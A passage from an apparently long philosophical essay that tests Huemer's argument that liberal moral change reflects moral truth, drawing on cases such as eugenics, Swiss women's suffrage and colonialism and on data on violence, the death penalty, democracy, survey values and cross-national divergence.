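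A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests taking moral judgements that have changed and counting how often each one flipped back, starting as early in history as possible. A random process should produce more flips than a directed one. However, a single issue would show little, because even a random walk of 30 steps has about one chance in seven of never returning to its starting point. The test therefore needs many reasonably independent issues.

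The sceptic can also improve the model by assuming that each decade's change tends to resemble the last, perhaps because young people like to go a little further than their parents did. If the correlation between one step and the next is 0.8, the typical distance after 30 decades is about 15 units instead of 5.5, and long runs in one direction are common. Fashions behave roughly like this, and if the same fashion affects several issues, they will also move together. So although the trend rules out a series of independent random steps, this kind of momentum could still explain it.

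The speed of moral change does not distinguish progress from fashion either. In the post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that if people are learning moral truths, their views should change fastest when they are getting the most relevant information. So a realist who thinks moral change has accelerated must show that people have recently had more experience to learn from, or have thought harder. Literacy, cheap printing and travel did increase over the last two centuries, but they would also have spread fashions faster.

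On the other hand, people don't always see history as progress toward their own values. *Moral Teleology* mentions Assyrians who complained about the young 4,000 years ago, and the Greek poet Hesiod thought he lived in the worst of five ages. Perhaps they were judging others by standards they had learned as children. Hindsight doesn't force anyone to believe in progress, but it still makes present values a poor measure of it.

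### Colonialism and eugenics

An observer in 1750 could have taken three centuries of colonial expansion for a moral discovery. A character in Slate Star Codex's dialogue raises this objection to Huemer, and another replies that today's liberal changes all fit together. But much of what the observer would have seen also fit together, since conquest, the slave trade, Christian missions and beliefs about European superiority supported one another. The trend also continued long after 1750. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the victors' administration and called the well-being of the peoples there "a sacred trust of civilisation".

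Huemer could reply that colonialism grew mainly because Europeans had better ships and guns, not because they had adopted a new moral view. The Romans had admired conquest too. This is reasonable, but it means we have to know why a practice spread before treating its spread as evidence. An observer in 1750 could have learned something about why colonialism spread. From 1513 the Spanish crown required its conquerors to read out a demand for submission before attacking, and they often read it in Spanish to people who did not understand it. Europeans had come to agree about colonial rule largely without hearing from the people they ruled.

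Eugenics is a harder case for Huemer, because it involved new moral ideas and many of its supporters were educated reformers. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for improving the human stock by selective breeding. By the 1920s the movement's supporters included the socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the economist John Maynard Keynes, the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger and David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University. Many of them saw eugenics as a branch of public health that would spare future children disease and poverty.

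Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and more than 30 American states eventually had one. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion, and Louis Brandeis, a leading progressive, joined it. American doctors sterilised at least 60,000 people under such laws. Denmark passed a sterilisation law in 1929 and Sweden in 1934, both under governments led by social democrats. Nazi Germany passed its law in 1933, and doctors there sterilised about 400,000 people.

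Eugenics also had opponents from the beginning. The only dissenter in *Buck v. Bell* was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic. The Catholic convert G. K. Chesterton published *Eugenics and Other Evils* in 1922, and Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930. Secular critics included the anthropologist Franz Boas and Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal member of parliament who fought Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 as a threat to personal liberty. In 1931 the House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against letting a sterilisation bill go forward.

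An educated American in 1927 could have seen eugenics as a moral discovery spreading from the best-informed people to everyone else. Its most prominent opponents included the Catholic Church, which also condemned contraception and divorce. This is awkward for Huemer's account of reformers, in which writers, professors and political leaders tend to notice moral errors first.

Huemer could say that eugenics was never part of the liberal trend, because it contradicted the moral equality of persons. In a 1999 essay excerpted in *Reflections on Elizabeth Anderson*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson lists eugenics alongside racism, sexism and caste as an ideology that ranks human beings by their intrinsic worth. That seems correct, but many supporters of eugenics also campaigned for women's rights or the welfare of the poor and saw no conflict. If people can tell only afterwards which reforms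 belonged to the liberal trend, the trend could not have helped them judge those reforms at the time.

### Winning without winning an argument

Some philosophers doubt that the history of liberalism is evidence for liberalism, even if the trend towards it was steady. Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, calls an explanation of a change in outlook *vindicatory* if it gives both those who held the earlier outlook and those who hold the later one reason to recognise the change as an improvement. The move from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's is a clear example. Einstein's theory accounts for the observations that supported Newton's, and Newton's equations are a good approximation to it when gravity is weak and speeds are low, so a follower of Newton could see by his own standards that this was an advance.

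Bernard Williams writes that we can see liberal ideas as having won, "but not necessarily as having won an argument". To win an argument, liberals would have needed an aim that defenders of the old order shared, such as freedom or reason, and that liberal ideas served better. Williams sees little reason to think the two sides agreed on such an aim until late in the process, because ideas of freedom and reason were changing. For example, a French nobleman in 1750 might have valued his freedom but understood it as the privileges of his rank. Evidence that equal rights would make more people free would not have shown him that those rights served anything he cared about.

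Williams also contrasts scientific crises with political ones. When a scientific theory is in trouble, everyone can see that it fails to explain something. The old political order's many crises were mainly of confidence and legitimacy, in which people stopped accepting their rulers' authority. Without a vindicatory history, liberals can still call the old order wrong, but Williams thinks they are then saying only that it fails by arguments whose point is that such orders should fail.

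This is a problem for anyone who says that people know moral truths by intuition. Williams points out that if intuition is a way of knowing, that has implications for history. Huemer accepts this and offers a history in which insight helped bring about moral change. Williams would ask whether the opponents of each reform had reason to agree that it was an insight.

Sometimes the two sides did share standards. When Frederick Douglass attacked slavery in 1852, he appealed to the Declaration of Independence and to Christianity, and most of his opponents professed to believe in both. They had answers, but by their own standards slavery needed a special defence. Williams is discussing the whole transition from the old order to modern liberalism and gives no detailed history of any single reform. His claim is more plausible about the fall of the French monarchy than about abolition in the United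 States.

Williams doesn't think liberals should be disappointed. The same history formed them and their outlook, and he thinks the wish for an outlook that is best from no particular point of view is an illusion. That may reassure a liberal who wants to go on defending equal rights, but it doesn't help a realist who wants to use the history as evidence.

### Progress and the passage of time

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replies to readers who had a similar doubt. He had recommended "future-proof" ethics, making choices that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress. The readers objected that future people will merely have different views, just as ours differ from those of people in the past. They also raised the circularity problem, and some saw no reason to care what the future will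 think of us.

Karnofsky answers that by progress he means changes that his reader would count as improvements, for instance because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, and not just whatever changes happen to come next. He does not think morality is objective, and he compares it to taste in art, which he considers subjective even though people can meaningfully call some tastes better developed than others. He expects most people to feel that the growing acceptance of homosexuality is more than a random change, even if they started out thinking that morality is just a matter of taste.

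Karnofsky is right that nearly everyone distinguishes progress from mere change. If a propaganda campaign made slavery popular again in 2150, few people today would call that progress just because it came later. But the sceptic attributes the feeling that a particular change was an improvement to hindsight, and many colonial officials had that feeling too. Karnofsky does not claim to have an argument for readers who see only random change, and says they have a deep disagreement with him. More usefully, he says he cares what a future version of himself would think if that person had reflected and learned more. This gives a reason to trust a later view based on how someone arrived at it.

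Hanson has more recently given reasons to distrust it. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (*Quillette*, 2024), he argues that cultures used to improve by something like natural selection. There were once thousands of small peasant cultures, and famine, disease or war often destroyed those whose values served them badly. Today a few very large cultures copy one another and are too rich to suffer much for their mistakes. Their values also change faster than before, partly because people admire activists who change them. With so little selection, Hanson thinks, harmful changes can build up, much as copying errors would in a gene that no longer affected survival. His main evidence is low fertility, which could eventually shrink the dominant culture and leave more room for groups such as the Amish, who have many children.

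Hanson's argument is a problem for Sauer, who relies on good institutions outcompeting bad ones. However, Hanson judges values by whether they help a culture survive and grow, which is not a moral standard, since the cruel hierarchies that spread with farming met it. A culture that gave up a profitable kind of slavery might be drifting in Hanson's sense while improving morally. Hanson does add to the sceptic's case by explaining how values could change greatly without any process correcting practical or moral errors.

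### Judging how a change came about

The main reply to the sceptic is to look at how people came to change their views. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that this lets us recognise progress without first assuming which norms are better. If people changed a norm through learning or discovery, we have reason to believe the new norm is an improvement. She describes how people can learn by reducing bias and through "experiments in living", in which they try out different norms and see what happens.

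She explains the first in a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). Powerful people tend to make moral rules that suit them, and they easily assume that everybody else finds those rules acceptable. Her example is the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century philosopher who opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women. He thought women should have their rights at once because denying them was unjust. He admitted that slavery was a grave injustice too, yet he proposed making many slaves wait decades for their freedom, partly to protect the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes. Comparing his two proposals suggests a bias that he had not noticed.

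Anderson thinks argument alone seldom corrects such biases. The people at the bottom have to engage in *contention*, her term for complaining, refusing to cooperate and disrupting the normal working of the rules they reject. This gives people in power both information and a reason to pay attention. For example, slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south and ask to become slaves, which contradicted American slaveholders' claim that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. Anderson compares such methods to blinded drug trials, which protect researchers from their own wishful thinking. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, she says the resulting conclusions are more reliable, but adds, "It doesn't mean that they're necessarily true."

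Experiments in living can correct reformers as well as their opponents. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery ended. Each society tried systems of free labour, and the freed people disputed the terms. Anderson finds that their participation produced more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have alone. The abolitionists were right to oppose slavery but did not know very well what freedom would require.

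Protest from below can also lead to injustice. In the 1870s, white workers in California, many of them poor, organised against employers who hired Chinese immigrants, and in 1882 Congress barred Chinese labourers from entering the country. A fairly powerless group had changed the law through contention. Anderson can answer that the Chinese workers had even less power and no real part in the decision, since they could not become citizens or vote. She says biases are more likely to be corrected when *all* affected parties can take part. But requiring this makes the test much stricter, and few historical reforms fully meet it.

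The philosopher Charles Taylor suggests a different test, which is whether a change can be defended in only one direction. He thinks people can often show that moving from view X to view Y is a gain without proving that Y is true, for example by showing that Y explains the difficulties X ran into. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, and they struggled to say what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Once physicists accepted that moving objects keep moving unless something stops them, they could explain both the cannonball's motion and why earlier thinkers had been stuck. Nobody could give an equally good defense of going back from Galileo to Aristotle.

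Another way is for Y to achieve something that X's supporters cannot dismiss, as modern science did with technology. Taylor also thinks some changes are gains by their nature, such as clearing up a confusion or noticing something one had ignored. A man unsure whether he loves a woman may realise he had wrongly assumed that nobody can both love and resent the same person. He then has good reason to trust his new view of his feelings over the old one.

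Taylor applies this to punishment. Europeans in 1750 knew that pain was bad, but many also believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the universe and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Once they had good reason to give up that belief, there was less to outweigh the badness of pain. This answers Williams, since people on both sides of the change could recognise that pain matters. But the answer depends on some common ground, and Taylor accepts that very different cultures may not share enough of it.

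Some philosophers go further and say that a good method is what makes a change progress. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) borrows a distinction from John Rawls. A criminal trial usually gives the right verdict, meaning one that matches the facts about guilt. By contrast, the result of a fair bet is fair only because the betting was fair. On a purely procedural view, moral progress is like the bet. Kitcher's more recent work can be read this way. He describes an ideal conversation among everyone affected, who are all well informed, feel sympathy for one another and treat one another as equals. A change counts as progress if it would survive an indefinite series of such conversations.

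This view doesn't appeal to hidden moral facts, but like Railton's theory it has trouble with people who have learned to accept their own mistreatment. Kitcher calls this false consciousness, and recommends that societies review their restrictions from time to time even if nobody complains. Silence is hard to interpret. In 1895 Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum on women's suffrage and let women vote in it. About 4% of eligible women voted, about 96% of them in favour. Opponents had encouraged women to stay at home, and afterwards cited the low turnout as proof that women did not want the vote.

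### The tests applied to eugenics and women's suffrage

Eugenics clearly fails Anderson's test. Carrie Buck, the woman in *Buck v. Bell*, lived in a state institution because officials had labelled her feeble-minded after she became pregnant. She said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her. Her lawyer had served on the institution's board, and he called no witnesses. When doctors later sterilised her sister Doris, they told her they were removing her appendix, so she could not contest it. Some victims did object once they were able to go to court. In 1996, Leilani Muir won a case against the Canadian province of Alberta, which had sterilised her as a teenager.

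Many of these facts were available in 1927, so applying the test then could have given a warning about eugenics without hindsight. Anyone who asked how its supporters had learned what the affected people could accept would have found that they had hardly tried. Looking only at the direction of educated opinion might instead have led someone to support eugenics.

Taylor's test gives a less simple result. Supporters of eugenics also thought they had corrected an error. They believed earlier generations had been sentimental, had known nothing of genetics and had ignored the interests of people not yet born. This sounds very much like noticing something one had ignored, so it is not enough for reformers to describe their own conversion that way.

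The test works better on the later rejection of eugenics, since eugenicists cared about heredity and were often wrong about it. They treated feeble-mindedness as a single inherited defect, when poverty, poor schooling and crude tests explained many of the diagnoses. Even if it were a simple recessive trait, most copies of the gene would be in healthy carriers. The geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated in 1917 that stopping everyone who had the trait from reproducing would therefore take about 22 generations to reduce it from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A eugenicist could accept all these corrections by his own standards, and it is hard to imagine new evidence that would justify returning to eugenics.

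But the facts alone were not enough. Punnett took his result as a reason to find a way of detecting carriers. Someone today could know all of modern genetics and still favour sterilising people with Huntington's disease, which an affected parent passes on to half of their children on average. To object, one has to give weight to what those people want for themselves.

Swiss women's suffrage does much better on both tests. In 1959 two thirds of the Swiss men who voted opposed letting women vote in national elections, but in 1971 almost two thirds supported it. In the meantime, several cantons had let women vote in their own elections, so men elsewhere could see what happened. Women had also pressed their case for decades. A petition in 1929 collected nearly 250,000 signatures, and in 1969 thousands of women marched to the capital after the government proposed to sign the European Convention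 on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage.

The opponents had made predictions that the cantons could test, such as that politics would damage family life. As Taylor says of women's rights in general, opponents increasingly had to argue that equality would be right if not for some obstacle, and experience kept removing the obstacles. Voters could have ended women's suffrage only by ignoring what everyone had seen. Governments have sometimes taken the vote from women, as New Jersey did in 1807 after three decades of letting women with property vote. The legislators blamed electoral fraud, but they had not discovered that women were unfit to vote.

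Some Swiss men may instead have voted for women's suffrage in 1971 because they were embarrassed that nearly all of Europe already had it. A realist can say that the process was good enough for people to learn from, but not that every voter learned.

### Whether the tests rest on liberal values

A defender of hierarchy could object that these tests favour liberalism from the start. Anderson says in the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview that moral principles are those that people can "will together", which already counts against an arrangement that many of its members reject. Kitcher requires the participants to treat one another as equals. A slaveholder who thought that slaves' opinions did not matter would see no reason to accept either condition. The tests also depend partly on present opinion. Kitcher takes abolition, feminism and the gay rights movement as clear examples of progress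 and works out the ideal method from them. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* explains that the idea is to study the changes we are most confident about, but a sceptic will ask where that confidence came from.

However, the tests depend only partly on equality. Many illiberal societies have accepted that people should not be judges in their own case, and that a judge should hear both sides. In Seneca's *Medea*, written in a slave-owning society, a character says that someone who decides without hearing the other side is unjust even if the decision is just. Hearing from people also helps reveal what is happening to them. A king who thinks his subjects far beneath him still needs to hear their complaints if he wants to know whether his laws are making them miserable.

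This weaker test requires only that those in power find out how their rules affect people, and not rely on their own word for it. It discredits both Virginia's treatment of Carrie Buck and the claim that slaves were content. But it does not show that a slave's misery matters as much as a slaveholder's profit. A ruler could listen carefully to everyone and still decide that some people's suffering is an acceptable trade-off. Ruling that out requires a moral premise about how much each person counts, which the history of how people changed their minds does not supply.

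The tests also sometimes give little credit to reforms that liberals approve of, which is a good sign. In 1829 the British governor-general, William Bentinck, banned the burning of widows in Bengal. Indian reformers such as Rammohun Roy had campaigned against the practice, but much of the debate was about what Hindu scripture required, the men conducting it seldom consulted widows, and a foreign government imposed the ban. By Anderson's standards this was a poor process, yet almost nobody now doubts that the ban was an improvement. This suggests that the purely procedural view is wrong to say that moral progress consists in a good process, though such a process is still evidence of progress.

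## How consistent the historical trend is

Huemer and most of his critics start from the claim that moral attitudes around the world have become more liberal. This could mean only that attitudes have changed a great deal, that most societies have moved in a liberal direction, or that societies have converged and now differ less from one another. If support for some liberal norm rises from 10% to 30% in one country and from 40% to 80% in another, both countries have moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 50. The difference matters because Huemer says that if people can recognise moral truths, we should expect moral beliefs in different societies to converge, though perhaps very slowly.

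Most of the long data series record what people did or what the law allowed. Large surveys of what people in many countries think is right go back only to about 1981.

### Homicide and war

*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* puts the murder rate in Europe at about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 and about 3 today. Historians get the medieval figures by counting killings in court and coroners' records and dividing by an estimate of the population, which may be far off. Three killings in a year in a town of 5,000 give a rate of 60, but if the town had 7,000 people, the rate was 43. Doctors can now treat many wounds that would have been fatal in 1300, so violence has probably fallen less than the murder rate has.

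Medicine can't explain most of the fall, however, because much of it happened before surgeons used antiseptics. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that England's homicide rate was about 23 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 7 in the sixteenth and under 2 in the eighteenth. These dates don't fit easily with the idea of a single liberal trend, because by the time the rate had fallen below 2, British ships were carrying more slaves across the Atlantic than those of any other country.

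The figures for war are more controversial. Huemer cites estimates that between 10% and 30% of people in small-scale societies were killed by other people, mostly in war. Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) is Huemer's main source on violence, puts the twentieth-century share at about 3%, even counting genocides and famines caused by governments. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that the prehistoric sites in Pinker's sample were unusually violent.

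There is also a statistical dispute about whether war has declined since 1945. The number of deaths in a war varies enormously, and very large wars are not as rare as one might expect. Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that, for large wars, the chance of a given death toll follows roughly this rule:

P(a war kills at least x people) ∝ 1/√x

A war 100 times as deadly is only 10 times as rare, so one enormous war can kill more people than all the others in a century combined. A few decades without such a war tell us little about whether war is declining. Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could be confident that it was more than luck. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb also found no statistical evidence of a decline. Céline Cunen and colleagues used a different method and found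 that wars between states did become less deadly, probably from the mid-1960s. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since its records began in 1946.

Deaths in war are a poor measure of moral attitudes because they depend heavily on weapons and on the decisions of a few leaders. Huemer's evidence that people used to admire war supports his claim better than the death rates do.

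### Laws on voting, execution and forced labour

Women's suffrage is the most consistent of these series. In 1893 New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections, and today women can vote in every country that holds them, with the partial exception of the Vatican, where only cardinals elect the pope. Reversals have been rare. The main dispute is about how much the change means, since women can vote in many countries where voters do not choose the government, such as North Korea, which has had women's suffrage since 1946.

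The trend is less clear for the death penalty. The number of countries that had abolished it for all crimes rose from 16 in 1977 to 113 by the end of 2025, according to Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026). Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 145, including countries that have abolished it only for ordinary crimes or in practice. But more than half of the world's people live in countries that keep the death penalty, including China, India, the United States, Pakistan and Nigeria.

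Executions have also increased. Amnesty recorded 2,707 in 2025, up from 1,518 in 2024 and the most since 1981. These are minimum figures that exclude China, which Amnesty believes executes thousands of people a year. The increase came almost entirely from Iran, where recorded executions rose from 972 to 2,159. The recorded total for all other countries hardly changed, from 546 to 548. Only 17 countries carried out executions, close to the lowest number on record. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a change in world opinion.

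Some signs suggest that abolition of the death penalty has slowed. Motazedi (2026) notes in *Amnesty International Global Report (2025)* that no country abolished it in 2025, and that Chad and Peru set up commissions to consider bringing it back. In March 2026, Israel's parliament passed a law on the death penalty for terrorism.

The trend in forced labour depends on whether one counts countries or people. Far fewer countries have large-scale forced labour than in 1945, but the number of people in forced labour does not seem to be falling. Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million* summarises the latest global estimate, which is 27.6 million people in 2021, or about 3.5 in every 1,000. This was 2.7 million more than in 2016, when the rate was 3.4 in every 1,000, but the change in the rate is so small that it could be measurement error. The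 often-quoted figure of 50 million people in "modern slavery" also includes 22 million in forced marriages, according to UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022), so it is not directly comparable with older counts of slaves.

### Democracy

The trend towards democracy has reversed. V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate elections, courts and civil liberties in almost every country. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to count 36 democracies 50 years ago, 95 in 2016 and 87 at the end of 2025, when there were 92 autocracies. Some countries are close to the line between democracy and autocracy, so the number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and growing in 18.

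How far back the world has gone depends on how one takes the average:

| Average level of liberal democracy | Peak | Fall since the peak | Back to the level of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country counts equally | 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Each person counts equally | 2003 | 30% | 1978 |

Nord and colleagues prefer to count people rather than countries, because progress in a tiny country does not make up for decline in a huge one. By that count, 74% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2025, compared with 50% in 2005. India has about 18% of the world's people, so the 2025 figure would be about 56% if V-Dem still classed India as a democracy. But counting countries probably makes more sense for an argument about how many societies have discovered a moral truth, and by that measure the decline is much smaller.

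Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined generally. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked at measures that don't depend on expert judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, or that leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways.

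*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), a study by V-Dem researchers, tested whether pessimism about the world leads experts to rate their own countries lower. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. A randomly chosen half had to think about the global trend before they answered questions about their own country. Doing so did not significantly change their answers about democracy there, though it did make them more negative about local restaurants. The experiment is reassuring but not conclusive, because experts who had been reading about the decline of democracy for years would already have had it in mind without the prompt.

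Torture, which is on Huemer's list, may be the part of the V-Dem data most relevant to the argument about moral truth. Nord and colleagues report that freedom from torture had declined substantially in 33 countries over the previous decade. But governments can become more brutal without their citizens coming to approve of it, so we also need to ask people what they think.

### What people say is right

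Overcoming Bias quotes Huemer as saying that it is hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved in an illiberal direction. This is hard to check, partly because he chose the issues. Hopster thinks the appearance of a liberal trend is partly due to selection bias and a Western perspective, though he accepts that there is a real trend.

International surveys are a fairer test because their designers were not trying to prove that the world is becoming more liberal. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) used them in *Global directions of change in moral norms* to study 33 moral questions in 94 societies, mostly since the 1980s, though few societies had data on every question. The researchers measured how fast the odds of holding an opinion changed, where the odds are the share of people who hold it divided by the share who don't.

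| Opinion | Countries | Change in odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 92 | up about 90% |
| Divorce can be justified | 93 | up about 43% |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | 42 | down about 32% |
| Immigrants should have the same rights | 25 | down about 21% |
| Adultery can be justified | 37 | down about 22% |
| Parents can be justified in beating their children | 35 | up about 15% |

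If 20% of people accept homosexuality, a 90% increase in the odds brings the share to about 32%. Strimling and colleagues tested whether different societies were changing in similar ways by splitting them at random into two halves 300 times and comparing the average changes in each half. The correlation was always strong, between 0.57 and 0.95, so societies do seem to be moving in a common direction, at least on average.

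Acceptance of choices about sex, marriage and one's own life increased most consistently in these data. This direction differs somewhat from the one Huemer describes. Support for immigrants' rights fell, which goes against moral equality, and acceptance of beating children grew, which goes against his opposition to violence. Huemer also treats weaker condemnation of adultery as a sign that liberal beliefs have overcome an evolved bias, but acceptance of adultery fell.

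Some of these changes have also partly reversed. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% by 2025. Republicans' support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% to 41% between 2022 and 2025. Laws have changed in both directions. Thailand introduced same-sex marriage in January 2025, and later that year Burkina Faso made homosexual acts a crime for the first time.

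Polls about women's roles have caused similar alarm. In a 2026 survey of 29 countries by Ipsos and King's College London, 31% of men in Generation Z (born since about 1997) agreed that a wife should always obey her husband, compared with 13% of baby-boomer men. But a gap between generations in a single year does not show that anyone's attitudes have changed. The gap could also be much larger in the combined figures than in any single country, if more of the young men lived in countries where people of all ages tend to agree. The American decline is better evidence of a reversal because Gallup has asked the same question for over 20 years, although three years of decline after two decades of growth could still be a pause.

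### Are national values converging?

Countries' values can move in the same direction without converging, and national values have moved apart since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, they calculated the average answer in each country and then the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how widely countries are spread out. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and it grew most for tolerance and obedience. It increased by 141% for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable.

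Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who said it was fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. More often, countries moved in the same direction, but one moved further than another. Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

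The survey has added countries over the years, which could have produced the divergence by itself, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with the same 33 countries throughout. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s and the 2010s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s, so divergence may be slowing. The values of neighbouring countries have also converged somewhat. The study covers only 40 questions and does not cover the years before 1981.

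A realist could reply that societies often diverge on the way to agreement. Suppose every country eventually adopts a norm, but some do so earlier than others. If a share p of them has adopted it so far, and we score each country 1 or 0, then:

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p))

If each country is scored 1 for having adopted a norm and 0 for not, the standard deviation across countries is 0 when none have adopted it, 0.3 at 10%, 0.5 at half, 0.3 again at 90%, and 0 when all have. Women's suffrage followed this pattern. In 1890 national governments agreed almost completely that women should not vote, by the 1930s they were deeply divided, and now they agree that women should. Someone who studied only the years from 1890 to 1930 would have found strong divergence.

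The reply shows that countries that have diverged could still converge later, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. If some countries were simply behind, they should be starting to follow. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same for four decades, while views in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more liberal. This is also a problem for the simplest version of the wealth explanation, since many Asian countries grew much richer in that time.

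Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, suggests that cultures diverge as they modernise because people use their new resources to live by the values they already have. He found some support for this in China, where regions that traditionally grew rice tend to be more collectivist than regions that grew wheat. Between 1982 and 2020 both kinds of region became far richer, but the correlation between rice farming and collectivist ways of living, such as three generations sharing a home, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. This is weak evidence, because China has only about 30 provinces, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and because living with one's grandparents is not a moral belief. The evidence for worldwide divergence does not depend on Talhelm's explanation.

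### Why countries are not independent cases

Counting countries makes the trend look better supported than it is, because the 113 countries that have abolished the death penalty did not all decide independently. The European Union does not admit countries that have the death penalty, and several eastern European countries abolished it in the 1990s largely because they wanted to join European institutions. Outside influence has also spread illiberal laws. Many former British colonies banned homosexual acts because Britain had written their criminal codes.

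Researchers call this Galton's problem. Francis Galton raised it in the 1880s about a comparison of marriage customs in different societies, some of which might have copied the customs from one another. *Reply to: Controlling for non-independence of nations* reports that most studies comparing values across countries still do nothing to correct for it. (Jackson and Medvedev did make a correction, and still found divergence.)

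A simple formula shows how much it can matter. Suppose there are n countries and the average correlation between any two of them is r. If each country's result has variance σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

For independent countries it would be σ² ÷ n. So the correlated countries tell us only as much about the average as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

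With 190 countries, the results are:

| Average correlation r | Effective number of independent cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

These values of r are illustrations. Nobody has measured a correlation for all moral change, and it surely differs between issues. But even a weak correlation removes most of the evidence. At r = 0.1, a million countries would provide only about as much evidence as 10 independent ones.

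The odds depend heavily on how many countries changed independently. Suppose each country that independently becomes more liberal is 1.05 times as likely to do so if realism is true as if its rival is. Then 190 such countries would multiply the odds of realism over its rival by more than 10,000, while 10 would multiply them by only about 1.6. So the number of countries alone gives Huemer little support. A few societies that became more liberal with little outside influence would help his argument more than a hundred that followed their neighbours or allies.

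### Has the moral circle grown?

People often describe the whole trend as an expansion of the moral circle. Animals seem to be the best non-human example. In 1822 Britain passed one of the first national animal cruelty laws, which protected cattle, horses and sheep. Many countries now have much broader laws. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens in 2012.

Over the same period, people have raised and killed far more animals. According to United Nations figures, farmers slaughtered about 8 billion land animals in 1961 and more than 80 billion a year by the early 2020s. The number killed per person rose about fourfold, from under 3 to about 10. Most are chickens, many of which live in crowded sheds. These figures leave out farmed fish, of which probably around 100 billion are killed each year.

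Whether the moral circle has grown to include animals depends on whether we look at beliefs or treatment. People today may well care more about a chicken's suffering than people did in 1822, and animal protection laws are evidence that attitudes have changed. But people also eat far more chickens, mainly because chicken has become cheap, and they rarely see how the birds live. If being inside the circle means that people give an animal's interests real weight when they act, most farmed animals are still outside it.

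The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in the essay *The Narrowing Circle* that the moral circle has also lost many members. For most of history, people gave great moral weight to gods, spirits and ancestors, making sacrifices to them and going to war over insults to them. Many societies also thought they had serious duties to the dead, such as tending their graves and keeping up family estates as they would have wished. Most people in rich countries now give these beings little or no weight. Branwen thinks that believers in an expanding circle count each addition as progress and ignore the removals, usually on the grounds that the excluded beings do not exist.

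People seem to have stopped caring about Zeus because they stopped believing in him, so their values need not have changed. But a realist who relies on this explanation has to treat additions to the circle of moral concern in the same way. If people began to protect animals partly because they learned that animals feel pain, or gave up racial hierarchy partly because they learned that theories of racial inferiority were false, then those changes were also partly changes in factual belief.

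The answer also does not cover everyone on Branwen's list. The dead did exist, and they had wishes about what would happen after they died. Fetuses exist, though people disagree about their moral status. Prisoners also exist, and in 2008 the United States imprisoned about five times as many people, relative to its population, as in the early 1970s. These cases show that "the circle keeps expanding" describes a selection of the changes, much as Huemer's nine issues do. They do not show that the circle has shrunk overall, because nobody has a good way to combine the changes for gods, hens and foreigners into one measure of its size.

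### Change, direction or convergence

Nobody disputes that there has been a great deal of moral change. Huemer's claim that the changes share a direction is also defensible, but in a weaker form. Average opinion has become more liberal on many questions and less liberal on some, and decades of gains can be partly lost, as has happened with democracy.

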